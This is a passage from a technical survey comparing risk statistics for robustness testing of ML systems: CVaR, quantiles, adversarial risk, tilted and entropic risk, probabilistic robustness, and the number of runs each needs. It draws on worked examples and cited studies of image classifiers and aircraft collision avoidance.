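The tester can avoid the bias by fixing t before the runs. Then t + max(C − t, 0)/α is an ordinary cost, its sample mean is unbiased, and the procedure for expected cost applies to it. Because its true mean is never below CVaR, a system that meets the threshold on this cost also meets it on CVaR. However, a badly chosen t makes the passing set smaller. At α = 0.05, t = 0 gives exactly the right set for B, but A's set ends at ε = 0.25 instead of 5. With t = 0.49, A's set ends at about 4.9, but B's ends at 0.01 instead of 0.5. The tester could use a small separate batch of runs to estimate a good t.

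### Modelling the cost of each input

If a run takes an hour and each CVaR estimate needs 100 runs, evaluating a single value of ε takes more than four days. Cakmak and colleagues therefore fit a Gaussian process to the individual costs, as the joint models for quantiles do, and derive the risk measure from it.

The expected cost is a weighted sum of the costs of individual inputs, so it is Gaussian when those costs are jointly Gaussian. CVaR generally isn't, because it averages only the worst costs, and which inputs those come from depends on the costs themselves. For example, with two equally likely inputs and α = 0.5, CVaR is the larger of the two costs. If the model predicts 0 for both, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the larger cost has a mean of 0.56 and isn't Gaussian. A tester who computed CVaR from the two predictions would get 0 and understate the risk.

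Cakmak and colleagues use simulation instead. They draw a complete set of costs from the model, sort them, average the tail, and repeat. In a robustness test, ε would enter the passing set if at least 90 per cent of the simulated CVaRs were below c. Their printed formula for the tail average includes one cost too many when the tail holds a whole number of costs. On the ten tracking errors it gives 10 instead of 8, so the minimisation formula is safer. The exact calculation behind MILE relies on Gaussian predictions, so it no longer works. Cakmak and colleagues' rule for choosing the next run can't directly replace it, because that rule is designed to find the single setting with the lowest risk, and a robustness test has to find every setting whose risk is below a threshold.

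*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds that need no Gaussian assumption about CVaR. If the model gives an interval for the cost of each input, the true CVaR lies between the CVaR of the lower ends and the CVaR of the upper ends, because CVaR is monotonic. Take the five equally likely inputs from the discussion of quantiles, with intervals of 0–1, 1–2, 2–5, 3–4 and 6–12. At α = 0.4 the tail contains two of them, so CVaR lies between (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 and (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5. An earlier algorithm, CV-UCB, tests the input with the widest interval, because the gap between the two bounds can't exceed that width. Here it would test the input at 6–12, although testing that input did not help with the quantile. If the cost turned out to be 7, CVaR would lie between 5 and 6.

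These intervals are reliable only if the kernel is right. Margraf and colleagues show a cost function with a narrow ridge of high values along one range of the random input. A kernel that assumes slow variation smooths the ridge away, and optimizing the model then gives a design close to the worst one. This error matters more for CVaR than for the mean, because the ridge covers few inputs but makes up most of the tail. To address this, they start with a list of candidate kernels, test where the candidates disagree, and discard any whose prediction errors grow too large to be noise. The guarantee holds only if the list includes a correct kernel.

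None of this carries over to images. *Multifidelity conditional value-at-risk estimation by dimensionally decomposed generalized polynomial chaos-Kriging* (Lee and Kramer, 2023) estimates CVaR for aerospace composites with 20 and 28 random inputs, which is already high-dimensional for this kind of surrogate model. The surrogate adds a Gaussian process to a polynomial, and keeps the polynomial small by limiting how many inputs can interact. By their formula, a cubic polynomial with interactions between pairs has 1,219 terms for 28 inputs, and would have about 150 million for a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels. Lee and Kramer also found that a surrogate used alone gives a biased CVaR, which they corrected with runs of the full simulation.

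Describing each image by a few numbers doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason as with quantiles. For design B, the model could give a CVaR of 0.05ε when the correct value at α = 0.05 is ε. The tester's remaining option for images is to run many of them at each ε and model the tail average as a function of ε alone.

### Heavy tails

How well a sample CVaR matches the true one depends on how heavy the tail is. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, assumes that the mean of C^(1+λ) is finite for some λ up to 1, where a smaller λ allows heavier tails. The error from n runs then shrinks in proportion to

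(1/α) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)).

At λ = 1, halving the error takes 4 times as many runs, as it does for an ordinary mean. It takes 8 times as many at λ = 0.5 and 32 times as many at λ = 0.25. At α = 0.05, the factor 1/α multiplies the error by 20. The paper also proves that no method can achieve a better rate without stronger assumptions.

However, the paper's bound for the plain sample CVaR is too optimistic. It claims that the error grows only with the logarithm of the confidence required. With λ = 0.5, α = 0.05, 10,000 runs and the mean of C^1.5 equal to 1, the estimate should exceed the true CVaR by more than 3.7 with probability at most 0.001. But a system that costs 29,240 on 2 inputs in 10 million and 0 otherwise meets the assumptions and violates the bound. A sample of 10,000 contains one of these inputs with probability 0.002, and the estimate is then at least 58, when the true CVaR is 0.12.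 The paper's alternative estimators, which cap extreme costs, are meant to prevent such jumps. Testers should be wary of them, because the capped cost may be the crash that the test was supposed to find.

CVaR has a further source of error, because the tester must also estimate where the tail begins. As with the quantile criterion, that boundary can jump if few costs lie near it, but this needn't change CVaR much. For the ten tracking errors, every t from 4 to 6 gives a CVaR of 8. A jump matters more when engineers tune a system to minimise CVaR, since the boundary determines which inputs they work on.

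The paper also constructs a case in which one of two systems has the lower true CVaR, but changing a single observation reverses the choice with a probability that falls only slowly as n grows. The mean probably shares this weakness, although the paper says it doesn't. Among 12,452 costs, a crash that costs 1,000,000 adds about 80 to the mean, which could also reverse a comparison. The same crash adds about 1,600 to the CVaR at α = 0.05, so the difference is mainly one of degree.

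### A study of aircraft collision avoidance

CVaR can also guide the design of a system before testing. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, trained a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images so that a controller could climb or descend in time. They tested it in 1,000 simulated encounters that would each end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft acted. Their method reduced near collisions by 37 per cent compared with ordinary training.

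The method scores each possible perception error in a given situation by its risk, which is the CVaR of the costs that follow the error. Here the cost is higher the closer the two aircraft come vertically. Corso and colleagues added this risk to the training loss. They also generated more training images of situations in which failing to detect the other aircraft makes the most difference, mostly those with just enough time left to avoid a collision.

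Most of the 37 per cent reduction doesn't depend on a tail average. The new training images alone brought a reduction of 33 per cent, and the weights used to generate them come from the risk function at the setting where CVaR equals the expected cost. The added loss term alone brought only a slight improvement, and the paper doesn't state which tail fraction it used for the aircraft. The study does support training on the consequences of errors. The network's recall, the share of aircraft it detected in a uniform set of test images, was 0.38 with ordinary training and 0.39 with the full method, so it became safer by detecting aircraft when detection mattered.

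Corso and colleagues compared several tail fractions on a simulated pendulum like the one Katz and colleagues used. With ordinary training, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 of 500 steps. Adding the risk term raised this to between 473 and 492 steps at four settings and to 391 at a fifth. Performance dropped when the tail fraction was too small. The risk function was then probably based on later errors so bad that the pendulum would fall however accurate the network was now, so training did little to reward accuracy.

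## The worst case and the statistics between it and the mean

As the tail fraction α shrinks to zero, CVaR approaches the largest cost any input can produce. Under this worst-case statistic, design A still passes up to ε = 5, so its passing set has size 0.5. Design B passes only at ε = 0, because at every ε above 0 some inputs, however rare, have a cost of 10. Its passing set therefore has size 0.

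"Worst case" can also refer to the perturbation. Many published tests search for the most damaging change to each input and then average the cost over the inputs. The result is very different from the cost of the worst input.

### Worst input, worst perturbation, or neither

The tests described so far apply one known change to every input. In tests of image classifiers, ε is more often a limit on the size of the change. The tester allows any change δ in a region Δ_ε, such as all changes of at most ε to each pixel, and so has to summarise the costs over changes as well as over inputs.

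| Test | Formula |
|---|---|
| Worst input at a fixed ε | max over x of C(f(p_ε(x))) |
| Adversarial risk | mean over x of [ max over δ in Δ_ε of C(f(x + δ)) ] |
| Average over both | mean over x of [ mean over δ of C(f(x + δ)) ] |

The average over both needs a probability distribution for δ, such as a uniform one over Δ_ε.

Suppose a tracker has these position errors, in metres, on three photographs.

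| Photograph | Darkened by 40 | Unchanged | Brightened by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With the shift fixed at +40, the worst error on any photograph is 6. If an attacker can choose any of the three versions of each photograph, the worst errors are 2, 6 and 4, so the adversarial risk is their mean, 4. If all three versions are equally likely, the mean error across all versions and photographs is about 1.7. The mean error under any single shift is at most 3. The adversarial risk is higher because the attacker can brighten the first two photographs and darken the third.

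The worst input matters to someone who can't accept a single failure and knows which inputs are possible. How often each input occurs makes no difference, so the result depends entirely on which inputs the tester counts as possible. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that removing the worst example from a test set would probably change a worst-case measure. A sample can also easily miss the worst input. At ε = 0.1, a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of design B's failures, and the tester would then wrongly pass the design.

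Adversarial risk suits a tester who expects an attacker to see each input and tailor the change to it, such as someone who alters images to get them past a content filter. It is still a mean over inputs, so the procedure for expected cost applies once the tester has found the maximum for each input. Adversarial risk never falls as ε rises, because Δ_ε grows with ε, so its passing set has no gaps.

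The average over both inputs and perturbations suits random disturbances. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made by imperfect machines. One network might withstand every allowed perturbation on 80 per cent of scans but fail under half of the random perturbations on the rest, so that it misclassifies 10 per cent of noisy scans. Another might misclassify only 5 per cent of noisy scans, but withstand every allowed perturbation on far fewer scans than the first. The first has the lower adversarial risk, but a hospital that worries only about random noise should choose the second. The average also takes little compute to estimate. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one random perturbation per input was often enough, because the estimation errors cancel out over a large dataset.

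### Finding a maximum

A tester usually searches for the worst perturbation with an algorithm called an attack. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input by a small step in the direction that raises the cost, moves it back if it has left the allowed region, and repeats. The highest cost found this way is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a harmful perturbation may exist even if the search finds none.

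In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 41.79 per cent of the test images correctly after a PGD attack with 10 steps, and 33.45 per cent after one with 20. A different attack, also with 20 steps, reduced its accuracy to zero. A tester who had used only PGD would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

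The result also depends on the region searched. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attacks. Such rankings often limit how much an attack can change each pixel. Other limits apply to the total change over all pixels, so an attack can change a few pixels by a large amount. The robustness scores were 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several kinds of limit than under the per-pixel limit alone, and 23.5 points lower under the most damaging kind. The size of such gaps depends on how much change each limit allows.

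Verification instead computes an upper bound on the cost over the whole region. Suppose part of a network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. Its maximum is 1. A simple verifier bounds each term separately. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the difference is at most 2. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum. Splitting the range of x into four equal pieces and bounding the difference on each piece lowers the overall bound to 1.5.

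That kind of splitting quickly becomes infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each one once would give 2^3,072 pieces. Practical verifiers split more selectively, but tighter bounds still take longer to compute. A tester can combine attacks with verification. If the costs found by attack average c or more, the system fails at that ε, and if the verified bounds average less than c, it passes. The result remains unknown for the range of ε in between.

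### L^q norms

The average over all perturbations and the maximum are two extremes, and a tester may want something less forgiving than one and less pessimistic than the other. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect them with a norm:

mean over x of [ ( mean over δ of C^q )^(1/q) ],

where costs can't be negative and q is at least 1. At q = 1 this is the average over both. As q grows without limit, it approaches adversarial risk, as long as the cost varies smoothly with δ.

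The parameter q is easiest to understand when the cost is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If a share v of the perturbations of one photograph cause a mistake, the term in square brackets is v^(1/q). For v = 0.01, the term is 0.01 at q = 1, 0.63 at q = 10 and 0.95 at q = 100. For v = 0.000001, it is 0.25 at q = 10 and 0.87 at q = 100. A larger q therefore gives small dangerous regions more weight. With graded costs, q is harder to interpret because it also controls how heavily severe errors count.

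A tester could also apply the norm over inputs, with the change held fixed. The norm is below c exactly when the mean of C^q is below c^q, so this is the same as raising the costs and the threshold to the power q and testing the mean, as in the discussion of reshaped costs.

The norm is hard to compute because at high q it depends mostly on rare, high-cost perturbations, which random sampling tends to miss. Rice and colleagues use path sampling. They start with random perturbations, then draw from distributions that weight each δ by C^t, raising t in steps from 0 to q. They estimate the norm as the geometric mean of the sampled costs. This works because the logarithm of the mean of C^t grows with t at a rate equal to the average log cost under those weights. Integrating this rate from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the norm.

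They compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the training loss as the cost and changing each pixel by up to 3 per cent of its range.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| With PGD attacks | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

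The attack-trained classifier has the highest loss at q = 1 and by far the lowest at q = 100. The estimation method matters just as much. With 500 random perturbations per image, the estimated losses at q = 100 are 0.717 for the noise-trained classifier and 0.743 for the attack-trained one, so a tester relying on them would pick the wrong classifier. Path sampling needed about the same amount of computing.

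For standard training, the estimate of 4.991 at q = 1,000 is far below the loss of 18.142 under attack. Fifty path samples may have been too few, but the high number of dimensions could also explain the gap. Suppose an image has a loss of 18 in one region and zero elsewhere. At q = 1,000 the norm would be 5 if that region filled about 10^−556 of the allowed space. Such a region need not be narrow in any dimension, since a box that covers two-thirds of the allowed range of each of the 3,072 pixel values fills only 10^−541 of the space. The gap was much smaller when Rice and colleagues perturbed images only by flipping, rotating, scaling and cropping them, which takes few parameters. The estimate for standard training at q = 1,000 was then 4.889, against 5.625 for the average of the highest losses found.

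### The entropic statistic

Another family uses exponentials instead of powers:

R_t = (1/t) · log E[e^(tC)],

with the natural logarithm and t above 0. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, apply it to the losses on different inputs, although a tester could equally apply it to the perturbations of one input. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies it with the entropic risk function in a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. It approaches the mean as t falls to zero and the maximum as t grows.

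The ten tracking errors used earlier have a mean of 2.4 metres and a maximum of 10. Their R_t is 3.0 at t = 0.1, 5.8 at t = 0.5, 7.7 at t = 1 and 9.8 at t = 10. For n costs, R_t is at most (log n)/t below the largest cost, which follows from a standard inequality in *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026). With the driving study's 12,452 data points, t would have to be about 94 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

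A system passes if E[e^(tC)] is below e^(tc). For design B this means

1 − s + s·e^(10t) < e^(0.5t), where s = ε/200.

At t = 0.1, the condition holds when s is below 0.0298, or ε is below 5.97, so the passing set has size 0.60. At t = 0.2, its size is 0.33. Design A's passing set has size 0.5 at both values of t, so which design wins depends on which value the tester chooses. The two designs tie at t of about 0.13.

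For small t, the statistic is approximately the mean plus t/2 times the variance, which gives 2.9 metres for the ten errors at t = 0.1, close to the exact 3.0. The entropic statistic never falls when a cost rises, because e^(tC) always rises with C, whereas the mean plus the full variance can fall. Li and colleagues also show that the entropic statistic equals the highest value, over all distributions of inputs, of the mean cost minus a penalty for how far the distribution departs from the original.

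The entropic statistic also limits how far good results can offset bad ones. If each input costs either −10 or +10, and t = 0.2 and c = 0.5, at most 13 per cent of inputs can cost +10, compared with just over half under the mean.

The parameter t is harder to explain to a pilot or a regulator than a tail fraction, partly because it depends on the unit of cost. A tester who switches from metres to centimetres has to divide t by 100 to get the same passing set. Entropic value-at-risk uses a tail fraction α instead. It is the minimum over t of R_t + log(1/α)/t, and it is never below the quantile. For the ten errors at α = 0.2 it is 9.1 metres, above the CVaR of 8.

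The entropic statistic has a more serious problem: it reacts too strongly to extreme costs. If design B's failures cost 1,000 instead of 10, its passing set at t = 0.1 shrinks from 0.60 to about 4 × 10^−44, whereas under the mean the same change shrank it a hundredfold. The entropic statistic is therefore a bad choice when people can't agree on the cost of a crash. If the cost distribution has a tail heavier than exponential, the statistic is infinite for every t.

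Estimates from small samples are too low on average. At t = 1 and ε = 4, the true value for design B is 6.1, but estimates from samples of 15 inputs average only 1.9, because three-quarters of those samples contain no failure. The tester can remove the bias by comparing the sample mean of e^(tC) directly with e^(tc), as in an ordinary test of expected cost. But each failure then counts as 22,026 and each success as 1, so the estimate remains very noisy.

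### Ignoring a share of the perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that neither q nor t has a clear relationship to how robust the resulting classifier is. Their alternative has a parameter ρ, which is the share of perturbations that the tester agrees to ignore:

mean over x of [ the smallest u for which C(f(x + δ)) > u with probability at most ρ over δ ].

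The quantity in square brackets, called the ρ-essential supremum, is the value-at-risk with tail fraction ρ, computed over the perturbations of one input. If the cost is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the statistic is the fraction of inputs for which more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations cause a mistake.

Ignoring a share ρ of the perturbations to each input differs from ignoring a share of the inputs. Suppose one classifier fails on 10 per cent of photographs under every perturbation, while another fails on every photograph under 10 per cent of perturbations. Averaged over photographs and perturbations, each has an error rate of 0.1. The first scores 0.1 at both ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, while the second scores 1 at ρ = 0.05 and 0 at ρ = 0.2.

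At ρ = 0 the statistic is adversarial risk, except that perturbations with a total probability of zero don't affect it. At ρ = 0.5 it uses the median cost for each input, which equals the mean if the distribution of costs is symmetric. Robey and colleagues state instead that the distribution of perturbations must be symmetric, but that isn't enough. If δ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the cost is δ², the perturbations are symmetric, but the median cost is 1/4 and the mean is 1/3.

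For images, a criterion with a small positive ρ is much closer to the average than to the worst case. For a simple problem with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, Robey and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier for any fixed ρ between 0 and 0.5 has an extra error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while at ρ = 0 the extra error does not vanish. This is because a random perturbation in many dimensions hardly ever points towards the boundary between the classes. With 3,072 dimensions and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball, only 1 per cent of them move the input towards the boundary by more than 4.2 per cent of the distance that an attacker could. Even at ρ = 0.000001, which ignores one perturbation in a million, that threshold rises only to about 8.6 per cent.

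The quantile is also hard to train on because it can change abruptly and estimating it takes many random perturbations per image. Robey and colleagues instead trained on the CVaR over each image's perturbations, which is never below the quantile and changes more smoothly. In 2022 they reported these percentages for CIFAR-10, with pixel values perturbed by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy, no perturbation | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under at least 99% of random perturbations |
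|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| With random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| With PGD attacks | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| DALE (another form of attack training) | 84.83 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

Their method kept almost all of the standard classifier's accuracy and had the best result in the last column. Its lead over DALE there was 5.65 points, although the paper's text gives it as more than six. On photographs of house numbers it scored 91.74, against 89.92 for the next best method, and on handwritten digits it led by only 0.2 points. It gave almost no protection against attacks on the photographs.

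### Training for one statistic and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in November 2025. They trained 229 classifiers on 7 datasets, using 10 network architectures and 13 training methods, and measured how each performed under attacks and under random noise. Training on attacks improved resistance to both. Training on random perturbations improved resistance to noise less than training on attacks did, and barely helped against strong attacks.

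They report the percentages below for one architecture on CIFAR-10, except for the last column, which is the product of the first and third. The noise changes each pixel by up to 3 per cent of its range. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks. AT-PR is a hybrid method that searches for attacks and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of mistakes.

| Training | Accuracy, no perturbation | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Withstand 99% of noise, share of correct images | Withstand 99% of noise, share of all images |
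|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.0 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR (Robey and colleagues' method) | 89.91 | 0.0 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| With PGD attacks | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 84.8 |

Zhang and colleagues score noise resistance only on images that the classifier gets right before perturbation. By that measure, attack training scores best by a wide margin, but it also makes the classifier wrong on many more unperturbed images, which the measure excludes. Over all test images, simple noise training scores best, at 89.4 per cent, and PGD training scores worse than no special training.

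This difference in counting explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results. Robey and colleagues count all images. Dividing their last column by the accuracy without perturbation gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that withstand noise, which is 97.6 per cent for PGD training and 94.4 per cent for their own method. Zhang and colleagues ranked the two methods in the same order.

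Zhang and colleagues think the earlier code was probably inconsistent in including misclassified images, and argue that a model isn't robust on images it reliably gets wrong. That is true, but the published formula counts those images as failures. For a user who cares about the total number of mistakes, the failure rate over all images seems more useful. The rate over correctly classified images is better for studying the effect of perturbations separately from ordinary errors.

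Training on PGD attacks has a clearer advantage over training on noise when the noise is stronger than expected. With changes of up to 12 per cent of the pixel range, a correctly classified image withstands an average of 94.85 per cent of perturbations after PGD training and 70.48 per cent after noise training. Multiplying by accuracy gives 79.5 and 66.4 per cent, so PGD training now leads on both measures. It also led on both when the noise followed a Gaussian or Laplace distribution, even against classifiers trained on that same distribution.

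Under 3 per cent noise, the PGD-trained classifier scored 11.4 points lower on test images than on its training images, compared with 4.8 for noise training and 3.9 for CVaR. One pass through the training data took 30 seconds with PGD, 3 with random noise, 61 with CVaR and 160 with AT-PR.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that train against random noise, since attack training already provides so much resistance to it. Their figures support this for users who also fear attacks or expect unusually strong noise. For a system that will face only mild noise, they suggest noise training, which is ten times faster and leaves fewer mistakes overall. The benefit of attack training also depends on the task, as Rice and colleagues' measurements show. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the average loss under noise from 0.453 to 0.733. On handwritten digits,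 PGD training lowered the loss from 0.043 to 0.039, but noise training lowered it further, to 0.032.

### When the distribution of perturbations is unknown

Every statistic that averages over perturbations, or ignores a share of them, needs to know how likely each one is. Most studies simply assume uniform or Gaussian noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a paper first posted in November 2025, look for the least favourable distribution instead:

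mean over (x, y) of [ min over ω in P of the probability that f(x + δ) = y ],

where y is the correct label, δ is drawn from ω, and P is a set of distributions whose perturbations all stay within the limit. Higher is better here, because this is a rate of success. The result lies between the success rate under attack and the success rate under any one distribution in P. If P includes distributions that put all their probability on a single perturbation, the minimum equals the success rate under attack, so the measure is only distinctive if P rules those out.

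In practice, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. A small neural network, trained to make the classifier fail, chooses the means, spreads and weights for each image. They create the perturbations at low resolution and then enlarge them to the size of the image, which saves computation but makes the perturbations smooth.

For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, the success rate on correctly classified images was 97.21 per cent under uniform noise, 76.29 under the learned noise and zero under AutoAttack. The larger ResNet50 scored 94.94, 86.84 and zero. ResNet18 is therefore more robust to uniform noise, while ResNet50 appears more robust to the least favourable noise.

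That reversal is less certain than it first appears, because the minimum comes from a search and may be too high. The network that chooses the noise relies on image features from another classifier. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues took those features from ResNet18 instead of ResNet50, ResNet50's score fell from 86.81 to 80.12, and its lead over ResNet18 shrank from about ten points to four.

Another experiment in the same paper shows the problem more directly. Noise that can depend on both the image and its label should be at least as damaging as noise that depends on the label alone, since the first kind includes the second. Yet ResNet18 scored 76.27 under the first kind and 64.88 under the second, so the search over the first kind missed a distribution that was at least 11 points worse. The paper describes its estimates as conservative. They are more conservative than estimates that assume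 uniform noise, but they are not a guaranteed lower limit on how often the classifier will succeed.

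## How many tests each statistic needs, and how rare failures are sampled

At any ε, a tester can only estimate a statistic from a limited number of runs, and some statistics need far more runs than others. For N independent runs, the large-sample standard errors are as follows.

| Statistic | Standard error | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | s/√N | widely varying costs |
| Failure probability p | √(p(1 − p)/N) | relative to p, rare failures |
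| Quantile, VaR_α | √(α(1 − α)/N)/g | few costs near the quantile |
| CVaR_α | s_t/(α√N) | a small α and widely varying costs in the tail |

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, t is the quantile, g is the probability density of the costs at t, and s_t is the standard deviation of max(C − t, 0). The maximum has no general formula, because the gap between the highest observed cost and the highest possible cost depends on inputs the tester hasn't run.

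Suppose the costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that a cost exceeds z with probability e^(−z). A standard error of one tenth of the true value then takes this many runs:

| Statistic | α = 0.05 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Quantile | 212 | 2,100 |
| CVaR | 244 | 3,200 |
| Probability of exceeding the quantile | 1,900 | 99,900 |

For these costs, estimating the mean takes the fewest runs, though at α = 0.05 the quantile and CVaR take only about twice as many. The failure probability takes the most because it changes quickly with the cost. At α = 0.05, where the quantile is about 3, a 10% error in the probability corresponds to an error of only 0.1 in the quantile.

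Design B, by contrast, fails on 2.5 per cent of inputs at ε = 5, so its mean cost is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 1.56. Fifteen runs, the number in the runway study, have a 68 per cent chance of containing no failure. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 975 runs, and reducing the standard error to one tenth of the mean takes 3,900. Estimating the failure probability or CVaR at α = 0.05 with the same relative precision also takes 3,900 runs, because all three statistics are fixed multiples of the share of inputs that fail here. If failures cost 1,000 instead of 10 and were a hundredth as common, the mean would be the same, but estimating it with that relative precision would take about 400,000 runs. The mean is therefore no easier to estimate than a tail statistic when rare failures account for most of it.

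The quantile at α = 0.05 is the exception, and is easy to estimate because it does not reflect the failures. Its true value for design B is 0, and 100 runs give exactly that value 96 per cent of the time.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the approximate relative error of a failure probability p, estimated from N simulations, as 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, whatever the value of p. For a failure rate of one in a million, an error of 1 per cent requires 10 billion simulations.

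The same reasoning applies to tail averages. The driving study has about 623 costs in its worst 5 per cent, but only about 12 in its worst 0.1 per cent. One more or one fewer crash among those 12 changes the CVaR at α = 0.001 by about a twelfth of the cost of a crash.

### What a run without failures proves

When every run succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, but the tester can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1 in 4,150 for 12,452 runs, and the exact bound for 15 runs is 18 per cent.

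Similar arithmetic gives a bound on a quantile. Each run has a probability of at least 0.05 of costing VaR_0.05 (the 95 per cent quantile) or more, so all n runs cost less with probability at most 0.95^n. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so the largest cost observed in 59 runs is an upper bound on the 95 per cent quantile with 95 per cent confidence. The same confidence for the 99 per cent quantile requires 299 runs. With 15 runs, the confidence for the 95 per cent quantile is only 54 per cent.

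A test with so few runs protects the user but can reject a developer's acceptable system. Design B at ε = 5 meets the requirement that at most 5 per cent of inputs fail, yet it would complete 59 runs without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. With 600 runs, the tester could allow up to 20 failures at the same confidence, and design B would pass about nine times in ten.

Testing at several values of ε also raises the number of runs needed at each one. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the bounds at 11 values all hold can split the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them, allowing each about 0.45 per cent. The runs needed at each ε then increase from 59 to 106.

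All of these figures apply only if the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. A system that fails on 5 per cent of inputs has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure. A tester who starts again with fresh inputs after every failed attempt, up to ten attempts in all, will pass that system 39 per cent of the time. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses a bound that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. After 1,000 runs, it adds about 0.075 to the observed failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a number of runs fixed in advance, adds 0.039. Both bounds are much looser than necessary when failures are rare. If none of the 1,000 runs fails, the exact calculation for a fixed number of runs gives an upper limit of 0.003 on the failure rate.

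### One band for several statistics

A tester may want to report a mean, a quantile and a CVaR from the same runs, or a regulator may ask for a different statistic afterwards. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds all of these at once using the cumulative distribution function (CDF), the probability that a cost is at most z, for every z.

The tester first sorts the n observed costs. A share i/n of the sample lies at or below the i-th smallest cost, but the true share of all costs may be lower. Snell and colleagues therefore replace i/n with a smaller number b_i, chosen so that with probability 1 − δ the true CDF is at least b_i at every observed cost. The b_i don't depend on the distribution of costs. They define a step function that lies below the true CDF, and the tester treats it as the real CDF. Because it puts too much probability on high costs, its mean,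 quantiles and CVaR are upper bounds on the true ones.

The simplest choice is b_i = i/n − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or zero if that is negative. At 95 per cent confidence, this subtracts 0.387 for 10 runs and 0.039 for 1,000. The only safe choice is to assign the subtracted probability to the highest cost that could occur. The table gives the bounds for the ten tracking errors used earlier, assuming no error can exceed 20 metres, and for 1,000 runs whose costs occur in the same proportions.

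| Statistic | Value in the sample | Bound from 10 runs | Bound from 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4 m | 10.1 m | 3.2 m |
| Quantile, α = 0.2 | 4 m | 20 m | 6 m |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 8 m | 20 m | 10.7 m |

With 10 runs, two of the three bounds equal the assumed ceiling, so they come from the assumption, not the test. Without a ceiling, the bounds on the mean and CVaR would be infinite for any number of runs. The method assumes nothing else about the distribution, but a tester who can't put an upper limit on the cost can use it only for quantiles.

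This band has the same width everywhere, which makes it too wide in the tail. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.01, the subtracted 0.039 exceeds the tail's total probability of 0.01, so the bound on CVaR is just the ceiling. The Berk–Jones band is narrower at the ends because it uses the exact distribution of each sorted value. Snell and colleagues also truncate it, dropping the low costs that don't affect the tail.

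*Quantile Risk Control* compared the bands on detecting objects in photographs, with costs between 0 and 1. The simple band guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.971, the Berk–Jones band 0.453 and the truncated band 0.419, while the CVaR on test data was about 0.21. For the mean, the Berk–Jones band guaranteed at most 0.088 and a method designed only for means guaranteed 0.055, while the observed mean was 0.048. Even with the best of these bands, the guarantee for a tail average can thus be twice the observed value. The *Quantile Risk Control* method has since had other uses, such as choosing prompts for language models in *Prompt Risk Control* (2023).

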